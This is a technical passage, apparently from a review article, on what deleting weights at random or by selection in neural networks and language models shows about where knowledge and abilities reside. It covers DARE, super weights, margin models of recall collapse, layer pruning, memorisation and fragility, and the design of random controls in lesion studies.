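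There is some evidence of overlap in real language models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* summarises work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on neurons associated with particular relations, such as that between a company and its founder. Knowledge of a relation was spread over many neurons, some neurons served several relations, and switching off one relation's neurons could affect other relations. These results make shared damage likely, but they don't measure how much of it random deletion causes, because the groups of neurons were chosen for their function.

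### Deleting a small change instead of the weights

One well-known result seems to contradict all this. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task, such as solving maths problems, which changes its weights. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, set a random share *p* of the differences to zero, and divided the rest by 1 − *p*. They then added the result to the original weights. They call this method DARE, for "drop and rescale".

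They could usually drop 90% of the change with little loss of performance. WizardMath-70B, a maths model with 70 billion parameters, still performed well after losing 99% of it, although the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not. (There was an exception among the large models: WizardLM-70B declined sharply on an instruction-following test at 90%.)

Deleting the fine-tuned weights themselves had a very different outcome. The table gives scores for three 13-billion-parameter models after only 10% of these weights were deleted.

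| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 67.20 | 8.56 |
| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K (school maths problems) | 64.22 | 0.38 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | HumanEval (programming) | 63.41 | 0.0 |

The formula for a single output accounts for much of this contrast. Suppose that fine-tuning changed each weight by 1% of its size, and that signs are mixed. The error, as a share of the whole output, is then:

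```
drop 90% of the change:     1% × √(0.90 / 0.10) =  3%
drop 99% of the change:     1% × √(0.99 / 0.01) = 10%
drop 10% of the weights:         √(0.10 / 0.90) = 33%
```

Dropping 90% of the change to the weights disturbs the output about a tenth as much as dropping 10% of the weights themselves. Causing an equal error would require dropping 99.9% of the change.

The size of the disturbance can explain the result without any assumption about where knowledge is. Yu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is in the original model and fine-tuning only unlocks it, but one of their own experiments supports the simpler explanation. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. Most of WizardCoder's weights differed from CodeLlama's by less than 0.0002, but many differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When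 Yu and colleagues measured the change from Llama 2 and dropped 10% of it, the HumanEval score fell from 63.41 to zero. The fine-tuned model and its abilities were the same in both cases, and only the size of the change differed.

For the fine-tuned ability to survive, the error must be small relative to the effect of fine-tuning, not just relative to the whole output. If the products that make up the change had mixed signs, dropping 90% of the change would cause an error three times as large as that effect. Yu and colleagues compared the stream in WizardMath-7B before and after dropping 90%, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.95 with DARE's rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it. Without rescaling, the model has mostly returned to its original weights, so 0.68 is a rough measure of how far fine-tuning had moved the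 stream. The random error from DARE moved it much less, so the products must largely agree in sign, which lets their errors average out.

In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on the error in one output that contains the same √*S* as the formula above, with *S* calculated from the change alone. When *p* is above one half, the bound implies that the error will be within 2.7 standard deviations at least 95% of the time. They also found the method's limits by testing fine-tuned models. WizardMath-7B scored 54.90% on GSM8K with nothing dropped, 47.10% after losing 95% of the change, and zero after losing 99%. MetaMath-llema-7B, which had unusually large changes, fell from 64.5% to 51.0% after losing only 10% and to zero after losing 30%.

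When DARE deletes 99% of the weight changes, it multiplies the remaining ones by 100, which restores the average output but amplifies the random error. Deng and colleagues got better results with a smaller multiplier, which shrinks the average output somewhat but reduces the noise. With this change, WizardMath-7B scored 35.63% instead of zero.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether each adjustment to a weight raises or lowers the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With random adjustments, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel. The researchers tested this on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by scaling some of the changes down and others up to compensate. When they chose at random which changes to scale down, the model scored about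 76% on GSM8K. When they chose by effect on the loss, it scored zero in four of six settings and 26.76% in the best. Their mathematical argument predicts almost no rise in loss at any rate of dropping, but the collapses at 99% contradict this. The increases and decreases cancel only while the disturbance is small enough for the effect of each adjustment to stay roughly constant.

The 13-billion-parameter model fails at 10% deletion, whereas Niu's much smaller network still recalled nine facts in ten after losing 9.4% of its block weights. But the two tests are very different. Niu's network has to name one entity, while a maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong step can ruin it. If the damage gave each token a 2% chance of ruining the solution, only about 5% of 150-token solutions would survive.

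### A few weights that matter more than millions

The typical-error formula is least useful when one product dominates the sum, because deleting 5% of the weights then has almost no effect 95% of the time and destroys the output the other 5%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, from some models can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

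Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the same research, reports that Llama-7B has only one super weight, located in the third layer, in the matrix that returns the MLP's result to the residual stream. It produces an enormous activation that later layers receive through the stream, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. This activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without the super weight, those words become far more likely and meaningful words less so. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, did little harm. A super weight is thus an extreme case of a shared calculation, since a single number affects the answer to every question.

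*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, the July 2026 replication discussed earlier, found that the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. It also found that zeroing the published super weights in four other models severely damaged each one.

| Model | Weights zeroed | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|
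| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

OLMo-7B kept much of its multiple-choice accuracy, but its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

The researchers had no published super weight positions for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the relevant matrices. Accuracy and perplexity barely changed. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so large magnitude does not identify a super weight. The researchers also conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but this test does not establish that. Finding super weights requires looking for activation spikes, and the five models may have some that ranking by size missed.

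If a model has *k* critical weights, a random mask that deletes each weight with probability *p* hits at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ:

| Critical weights | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 25% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% | 82% |

These are the chances of deleting at least one listed weight, which may not be enough to make the model collapse. The replication zeroed all of a model's listed weights together, so for models with more than one, it does not show that losing any single one would cause a collapse.

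The failures at 10% deletion in the DARE experiments are more likely due to ordinary error spread over millions of weights than to the loss of super weights. Apple lists only one super weight for Llama 2 13B, the base model for both WizardLM-13B and WizardMath-13B. If fine-tuning left it in place, two separate masks would both delete it only 1% of the time, yet both models collapsed.

If a network has super weights, the average over a few masks can be misleading. Suppose a model has three, that losing any one reduces accuracy from 75% to 25%, and that other damage is negligible. At 5% deletion, the average over many masks would be 68%, although each mask would score either 75% or 25%. A researcher who tried only three masks would have a 63% chance of deleting none of the super weights and concluding that the network was robust. Reporting the score for each mask would show the split if enough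 masks were tried.

In Niu's dense networks, by contrast, most of the variation in recall was between checkpoints, not between masks on the same checkpoint. If each checkpoint had a single critical weight, at least one of the nine masks would probably have deleted it at the largest deletion (an 81% chance at 17% deleted), and recall under that mask would have been far lower than under the others. This is evidence against one or two critical weights per network, but not against larger numbers. A checkpoint with 20 of them would lose at least one under 98% of masks, so its recall would be low almost every time. Some of the gap between Niu's checkpoints could have arisen this way, and searching each one for activation spikes could test this.

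## Why does recall hold and then collapse, and what can the curve compare?

A network recalls a fact as long as the right answer has the highest score, however small its lead. Random deletion can therefore remove much of that lead before recall falls, and slightly more deletion can then make many facts fail together. This is enough to produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop, even if the network has no separate store for facts. The curve measures how well a network tolerates random deletion. Researchers have also used such curves to compare how much networks memorise, but this is harder to justify because the training method also affects the curve, and two networks that compute exactly the same function can tolerate different amounts of deletion.

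### A margin model

In Niu's recall test, the right answer competes with 2,201 other words. Suppose that it leads all of them by the same margin *m*, and that deletion adds an independent random error to every score, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The network still recalls the fact if:

```
m + error of the right answer  >  largest error among the 2,201 rivals
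```

The error of any one rival rarely exceeds two standard deviations, but the largest of thousands of errors is much bigger. With *n* candidates it is roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, or 3.9 for 2,202 candidates. Recall should therefore fail once the noise nears a quarter of the margin. (The formula overshoots somewhat at this size. The average largest error is closer to 3.5 standard deviations, so the network still recalls half the facts when the noise is 29% of the margin.)

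The table shows the recall this model predicts. In the second column, every fact has a margin of 10. In the third, the facts are split equally among margins of 5, 10 and 20.

| Noise (σ) | Recall, all margins 10 | Recall, margins 5, 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 70% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 59% |
| 3.0 | 45% | 50% |
| 4.0 | 18% | 38% |
| 5.0 | 8% | 26% |

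When all facts have the same margin, they fail at about the same noise level, and recall falls from 93% to 18% as the noise doubles from 2 to 4. When margins differ, facts with small margins fail at lower noise than facts with large ones, so recall falls more gradually, from 70% to 38% over the same range.

The model simplifies real networks, where rival answers don't all score the same and errors aren't independent, because one mask damages calculations that all the questions share. If deletion raises one word's score on every question, that word may outscore the right answer on many of them at once.

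Niu's dense network also declined faster than the model predicts using the noise formula for a single matrix. Its mean recall fell from 77.7% to 19.4% as the share of block weights deleted rose from 11.3% to 17.0%. If the margins are equal, noise must grow by a factor of about 1.7 relative to the margin to cause that drop, but the formula gives only 1.27. Errors that build up from layer to layer could explain the difference.

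The same extreme-value calculation appears in research on how many facts a network can hold. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a single matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns that must match each of *p* random inputs to its own output. The matrix has stored a fact if the right output scores higher than all the others. For large matrices, the limit is:

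```
p · ln p = d² / 2
```

A matrix that stores every fact exists below this limit but not above it. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the same limit, *d*² = 2*n* log *n*, where 2 log *n* is the square of the extreme value above. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix raises the scores of right answers only just above the level that the highest-scoring rival is likely to reach.

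This suggests that a matrix filled close to its limit would have almost no margin to lose, and so no plateau. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the limit is about 28,700 facts. The blocks of Niu's dense network contain 144 times as many weights for 40,000 facts, so it is not surprising that the network could lose some weights without harm. But the theory covers neither transformers nor deletion, so it can't predict the plateau's length.

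### What a plateau and a cliff leave open

The first weights deleted may have stored something even if the recall curve starts flat. In the margin model, noise of 1.5 reduces the right answer's average lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 10 to 4.8, while recall is still 99.9%. The deleted weights accounted for about half of the lead, but recall measures only whether the answer is right. Recording the lead as well would show the loss from the first deletion onwards.

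In the margin model, recall collapses because the error grows gradually as weights are deleted until it is comparable to the margin. The model has no separate store, and no weight matters more than any other, so a sudden collapse does not show that deletion has reached a store of facts.

The point at which recall collapses also depends on the test, and a multiple-choice test can make a damaged network look almost intact. With noise at 40% of the margin, the network would recall 18% of the facts against 2,201 rival answers, but it would choose the right answer from four options 91% of the time.

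### Sharp collapses under other kinds of pruning

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour at a critical value, as when water freezes. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) applied the idea to small image classifiers trained on handwritten characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 steps and retrained the network after each one. The networks could lose up to 98% of their connections with little effect on accuracy. A four-layer network collapsed only when about 1% of its connections remained, and near that point its accuracy roughly followed the kind of power law that physicists use to describe phase transitions.

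This experiment measures how small a network can become with retraining, whereas random deletion measures how much damage an existing network tolerates without it. Pesce and colleagues report that without retraining, performance falls quickly and the critical behaviour is no longer visible. They draw an analogy with percolation, in which a network fails because it has too few connections left to link its parts. A loss of connectivity can't explain Niu's cliff, because a neuron with 768 inputs still has about 637 of them after 17% of the weights are deleted.

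Large language models also collapse abruptly when researchers remove whole layers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the margin in the model above in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. After each layer, they converted the stream into token scores and subtracted the best wrong option's score from the right option's. The difference was negative on average in the early layers and became positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

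The researchers then removed one layer at a time, always the one that changed the residual stream least. The first layers removed mostly came after the point where the right option took the lead, and accuracy held up. Once they removed earlier layers too, the right option stayed behind through to the output. The later a model's decision formed, the fewer layers it could lose, with a correlation of −0.96 across models and tasks, though this covers only three models.

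Shi and colleagues conclude that the early layers are fragile and the later ones largely redundant. Their tests on single layers of Llama3-8B give a less tidy picture:

| Layer removed | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Mean accuracy over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| 17 | 72.3% | 68.7% |
| 18 | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| 19 | 82.7% | 75.9% |

Removing layer 16, which comes before the decision forms, did hardly more harm than removing layer 19, which comes after it, and only layer 17 stands out. Also, the procedure usually reached the early layers after the model had lost many later ones, so the collapse may be partly due to how few layers were left.

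Random deletion of weights damages every layer slightly but removes none, so a loss of depth can't explain the sudden collapse in recall. The measurement could still show whether the right answer's lead shrinks gradually as the share of deleted weights grows, as the margin model predicts.

A sudden drop in accuracy can also come from a failure that has little to do with knowledge. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes pruning Qwen models built for mathematics and programming by 5% to 35%. Their scores declined slowly at first and much faster beyond 15% to 20%. In the same range, the models increasingly failed to end their answers properly. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from answers that never ended, even where the model could still solve the problem.

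### Reporting results on the cliff

If three checkpoints each fall from full recall to none, at 10%, 14% and 18% deletion, their mean recall drops in three steps. With many more checkpoints, the mean would become a smooth slope, and nobody could tell from it that each network collapsed suddenly. A mean of 50% could come from networks that all recall half the facts, or from an equal mixture of intact and ruined ones.

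In the middle of the collapse in Niu's results, mean recall was 59.3%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The largest possible standard deviation with that mean is 49 points, which would require every measurement to be either 0% or 100%. The results therefore fall somewhere between equal damage to every network and an all-or-nothing split, and only the separate values for each checkpoint and mask could show where.

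Something similar happens when networks grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. On tasks with longer inputs than those seen in training, the networks fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. An ability could seem to appear suddenly or gradually with size, depending on which seeds the researcher used.

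Results from different masks on a single checkpoint can also split into groups. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated hardware faults in OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit numbers. They flipped each bit with a probability of 0.03%, which alters about one weight in 400, and repeated this with 500 random seeds. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. The worst trial alone adds nearly 13 points to the mean perplexity of all 500.

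When Liu and Chen examined some of the collapses, they found single bits that could cause one alone. In the cases they traced, the affected weights all multiplied the same entry of the stream, which had a value of about 6 while its neighbours were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. (A flipped bit can do more harm than a deletion. Flipping the top bit moves an 8-bit weight by half its entire range, while deletion only moves it to zero.)

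If 5.2% of masks cause a collapse, a researcher has to try 57 masks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

A useful report would plot one curve per checkpoint, with a dot for every mask, and give the share of deleted weights at which each checkpoint falls to half its original recall. It helps to shuffle the weights once and delete progressively more of them in that order, because each order then gives a complete curve for one network.

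### Do steeper curves mean more memorisation?

The idea that fragile networks are those that memorise goes back to work on image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on pictures with true labels and others on pictures with some labels shuffled. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it, because the picture gives no clue to it. After training every network to close to 100% accuracy on its training pictures, they switched off units in ten random orders and measured that accuracy again. Networks that had learned shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss.

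Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. They also trained 192 networks on a standard set of images with various training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under each network's curve and its accuracy on new images. In these experiments, robustness to random damage was a good sign that a network had learned general patterns.

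But the same study shows how much the curve depends on training methods. Networks trained with dropout barely declined until the share of units switched off reached the share that dropout had switched off during training. Those that had memorised shuffled labels began to fail soon after that point, so their plateau reflected the dropout rate the researchers had chosen. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also made networks more robust.

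The kind of damage also matters. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) compared switching off random units with two ways of compressing a layer's activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds the activations by adding together a small number of patterns, without subtracting any. NMF distinguished best between networks with different shares of shuffled labels. Switching off random units also distinguished them, but less clearly. PCA was less effective than NMF because a few directions were enough to restore good accuracy.

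When Collins and colleagues tested each layer separately, networks trained entirely on shuffled labels did not fit the pattern of the others, apparently because they memorised in earlier layers. A researcher who tested only one layer could have ranked the networks wrongly.

A language model can predict text better than another and still be more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Longer training improved the models' predictions. But when they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, perplexity rose more in the models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, a model trained for longer could become worse than one trained for less time.

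The image classifiers showed the opposite pattern, with the more robust networks performing better on new data. The comparison isn't exact, because Springer and colleagues used noise of a fixed size, whereas a deletion removes more if longer training has made the weights larger. Still, their result is a reason not to treat fragility as evidence that a network lacks general knowledge.

Counting memorised passages directly doesn't solve the problem because, as *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) points out, a model that can hardly predict text will also fail to reproduce its training data. The study removed attention heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, using five random selections for each. In one comparison, GPT-2-XL could still reproduce 330 memorised sequences after random pruning, against 473 after a targeted method. But random pruning also badly damaged the model's language ability.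 In another comparison, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.3% to 20.1%.

Recall and general language ability may be hard to separate in principle. In a controlled experiment, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that when a model memorises natural-sounding text, the memory becomes entangled with the model's general language ability. Deleting parameters at random from such a model would reduce both, so a steep curve would not show which failed first.

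### Small averages, large local losses

Morcos and colleagues also found that units responding mainly to one class of picture were no more important to overall accuracy than other units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but also measured accuracy for each class. They used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting the weights of a single unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

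One of the 365 classes will always have the largest drop, and chance could account for some of its size. But the classes that dropped most matched what the unit responded to, which chance would not produce. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another to damage a chosen class as much as possible. After ten such removals, the class had dropped by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

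The same could happen with facts. Niu's invented world has 200 relations, so losing every fact about one of them would lower a network's average recall by only about half a point, which would look like part of the plateau. Reporting recall separately for each relation would reveal such a loss and show whether a damaged network fails on all kinds of fact at a similar rate.

Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated hardware faults in three open language models on 13 tasks, one fault per trial. An error that ruined the answer on one task could disappear or get corrected on another. The outcome also depended on the number format, which part of the model the fault hit, and whether it hit while the model was producing its first token. Early layers often corrected the faults, although these layers were the most fragile part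 of the model in the noise tests by Shi and colleagues. Predicting how a model will respond to one kind of damage from its response to another is therefore risky.

### One function, two curves

Liu and Chen's remedy for random collapses shows most clearly that a curve depends on more than what a network has learned. They rotated the activations entering a matrix and applied the matching rotation to its weights. The two rotations cancel, so the outputs stay the same, apart from small rounding differences when the weights are stored as 8-bit numbers. But the rotation spreads out the unusually large entries. If it spread an entry of 6 evenly over 768 positions, each would receive about 0.2. In experiments with 1,000 trials, random bit flips never caused a collapse in the rotated models.

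The effect of deletion also depends on the choice of coordinates. The two small matrices from the earlier explanation of shared weights perform the same calculation in different coordinates, yet losing one weight disturbed both facts in the first matrix and erased only one fact in the second. A researcher could make a similar change in a transformer by rotating the output of an attention head's value matrix and undoing the rotation in its output matrix. The network would still give the same answers, but the same random mask could do a different amount of damage.

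## What does a random control add to a targeted deletion?

A random control tests whether it matters which parameters a researcher deletes. If deleting a chosen set harms an ability more than deleting random sets of the same kind, the ability depends more on the chosen parameters than on the random ones. It may also depend on other parameters, and the chosen ones may do something other than store knowledge. The evidence is stronger when the random sets closely resemble the chosen one and when the researcher tries many of them.

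### Five heads that matter for school maths

Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the few that it needs for maths. Building a set of five by testing every head at each step would take 5,120 evaluations, so they used random deletion to search faster. They switched off a random 2% of the heads, measured accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems, and repeated this with 100 masks, so that each head was off about twice. They then fitted a simple sum to the results:

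```
accuracy under a mask = baseline + effects of all the heads that the mask switches off
```

The fitting method, Lasso, pushes most of the effects to zero. The five heads with the most negative effects became the target. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test | Five chosen heads off | Five random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 (6.8) | −6.0 (5.8) |
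| Arithmetic (plain sums) | −60.2 (4.3) | +0.9 (3.9) |
| Mean of four general tests | −1.0 (0.8) | −1.1 |

Bair and colleagues chose these heads because switching them off lowered the GSM8K score, so we would expect this to do more harm there than switching off random heads. The other two rows are more informative. The search never used the plain sums, yet accuracy on them fell even further. Switching off either set of heads lowered scores on the general tests by about one point, so switching off the chosen heads did not do more damage to everything.

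The five heads are not enough for maths on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept only the chosen heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Removing a different five can also do similar harm. A slower search that tested every head individually found a set whose removal lowered the score by more than 40 points, but on average only about a third of its top five heads matched those from the fast search. Two heads cause much of the harm, together accounting for a drop of 35 points.

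Those two heads also show why a large drop need not mean that the deleted parts store knowledge. Bair and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one head attends mostly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without these heads, the model could get the sum wrong even if the parts that do the adding were undamaged.

### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Speech is effortful and ungrammatical in Broca's aphasia, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce both types in the dense model OLMo and in a mixture-of-experts version of it.

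They fine-tuned one copy of each model on transcripts from patients with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts from patients with Wernicke's. During this training they recorded each weight's size and how strongly the loss depended on it, and ranked the units by the product of the two. In OLMo the units were MLP neurons. They then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of units by overwriting their weights with random values, and gave the model a text version of a clinical aphasia test. The test is scored from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored about 94 to 95.

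Damaging the chosen units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random ones. Random damage also lowered the score, and did so more as the number of units grew, so targeted damage had to lower it further to show that the choice of units mattered.

In OLMo, however, the Broca and Wernicke curves converged as the damage increased. The ranking had found neurons that matter more than average for the language test, but the total score gives little evidence that it had separated two kinds of impairment. A random control can't show whether it had, because deleting either set did more damage than deleting random neurons. The researcher has to compare the two sets directly, ideally on tests that the two deletions should affect differently (a later section discusses such double dissociations).

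A damaged model can also produce nonsense that only looks like aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier designed to guard against this, trained on speech from patients and healthy people, with an extra class for machine failures such as endless loops and stray brackets. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and searched for attention heads whose removal made the classifier label the answer as aphasic. They succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, compared with only two when they deleted the 1% of weights that mattered most for producing healthy speech.

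That search kept adding heads until the classifier gave the intended label a probability above one half, so the success rate partly reflects the search itself. The search makes hundreds of attempts, so a random control would be fairer if it also made hundreds rather than one. The study includes something close to this, a different search that tried up to 1,280 sets of heads per combination and favoured those with high classifier scores. It succeeded for 23 of the 42 combinations, and most of its failures were machine-like nonsense. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers from damaged models, which is better evidence than the success rate because the search did not use the experts' judgements.

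### Picture naming: when the choice made no difference

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged model with individual stroke patients. They gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, a standard picture-naming test and sorted its answers into seven categories, such as correct names, related words ("moth" for a butterfly) and invented words. They did the same for 278 patients.

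Yang and colleagues damaged the model with noise rather than deletion. They picked one of its 40 layers and a random 10% to 100% of that layer's 5,120 units, where a unit is one entry of the stream with all the weights that read or write it in that layer. They then multiplied each affected weight by a random factor centred on one. This flipped the sign of 18% to 31% of those weights, depending on the noise level. For each patient, they searched 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise level for one that reproduced the patient's mix of answers.

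In this study the usual roles are reversed, since the main experiment used random units and the control used chosen ones. For the control, they picked the units whose activity changed most during picture naming, a procedure called a localizer. With these units, the model's typical results matched 58.3% of patients in at least six of the seven categories. With random units, the figure was 59.4%. (Both are reported for the same 20 random seeds, but another table in the supplement gives 62.9% for random units with 20 seeds and 59.4% with 50, so the random units may have done better still.)

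This does not show that the units are interchangeable. When noise affects half the units, the random and chosen sets share half their members on average, and when it affects every unit, the sets are identical. The average overlap across the ten proportions tested is 55%. The search could also have hidden a difference, because if noise in the chosen units did more damage, a lower noise level might produce the same mix of answers. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the best-fitting combination was the same for 95% of patients whichever units were used. A sharper test would damage only a small proportion of the units, keep the noise level fixed, and compare picture naming with another task.

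The study also shows how much repeated attempts can inflate a reported result. When Yang and colleagues counted the best of 50 random seeds for each patient instead of the median, the share of patients matched rose from 55.8% to 97.8%. Reporting the best result for a chosen set but the average for a random set will make the chosen set look better, even if the two are equally good.

### Specific harm or general breakdown?

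In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used random deletion to check that their results did not come from losing weights in general. They gave the text of *The Little Prince* to six models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each model's final vectors to predict the brain activity of 112 people who were scanned while listening to the story in their native English, Chinese or French.

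They fine-tuned each model on the three languages separately and scored every weight by its size and by how strongly the loss depended on it. Then they deleted the 1% of weights with the highest combined scores, and the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60%. They compared this with the effect of deleting weights at random, to separate the effect of removing these particular weights from the effect of removing any weights.

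But the targeted deletion had severely damaged the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability. A model this damaged would predict almost anything poorly. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the random control does not fully rule out general damage as the explanation, and suggest comparing deletions that remove different weights but damage overall language modelling equally.

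Their deletions for single languages are more convincing. For each language, they deleted the 1% of weights that mattered most for it relative to the other two. In the model they use as an example, this harmed the prediction of brain activity most for native speakers of that language. General damage would not produce this match. Each set is also a control for the other two, since the researchers chose all three by the same method and deleted the same share from every layer. The separation was incomplete, because deleting either the English or the French weights affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

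General damage can also make a random deletion look better than a targeted one. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, the memorisation study mentioned earlier, removing random heads from GPT-2-XL erased more memorised sequences than a targeted removal did, but it also raised perplexity from about 10 to 147. To compare the two methods fairly, a researcher could remove random heads only until perplexity reaches the level caused by the targeted removal, then count the memorised sequences.

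### What a control can match

Each property that the random sets share with the chosen one rules out another explanation for the difference in harm.

| Property matched | How to match it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Delete as many units as in the target | Any deletion of this size does as much harm |
| Layer and matrix type | Draw the same number from each matrix | Any damage in this place does as much harm |
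| Weight size | Draw weights of similar sizes | Any weights this large matter as much |
| Activation change | Use sets that change the stream by the same amount | Any disturbance this large does as much harm |
| Overall damage | Compare sets with the same effect on perplexity or an unrelated task | The model has broken down in general |

The five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B matched the targeted heads only in number. Number is the easiest property to match, but matching it can still leave large differences in other properties.

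Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, show that the effects of random deletion depend on where the weights are. They deleted random weights from one matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters, and had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to the MLPs more often led to vague or off-topic answers, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. Deletions in early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while deletions in the later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word forms.

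No method had picked out these weights as important, so the differences came from their location. Suppose a researcher deletes chosen weights from one early MLP and compares the result with random deletions from the whole network. The symptoms could differ even if deleting any other weights in that MLP would have had the same effect. Random deletions from the same layer and matrix would reveal this.

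Deleting the same share of an attention matrix and an MLP matrix removes more parameters from the MLP matrix, because it is larger in these models. Roll and colleagues therefore also compared attention and MLP deletions that produced a similar number of symptoms or answers of a similar length. The kinds of symptom still differed, so the difference was not just a result of one type of deletion doing more damage.

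Weight size matters because many methods for choosing weights, including the scores Cui and colleagues used, favour large ones. If the weights in a matrix are normally distributed, the largest 1% account for about 8% of the sum of squared weights, whereas a random 1% accounts for about 1%. Deleting the same number of weights at random would then disturb the matrix much less than deleting the largest ones, even if the large weights had no special function.

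To match weight size, a researcher can sort each matrix's weights into narrow size bands, count the target weights in each band, and draw the same number of other weights at random from that band. The size-matched control in the April 2026 study of harmful answers, described in the first section, had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that the targeted deletion worked merely because its weights were large. Matching is difficult if the target includes most of the largest weights, because too few others of that size remain to draw from.

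Weights of equal size can have different effects because some receive stronger inputs than others. To account for this, the researcher matches deletions by how much they change the activations. This means running the same text through the intact and damaged networks, measuring how much the residual stream changes, and keeping only the random deletions that change it about as much as the targeted deletion does.

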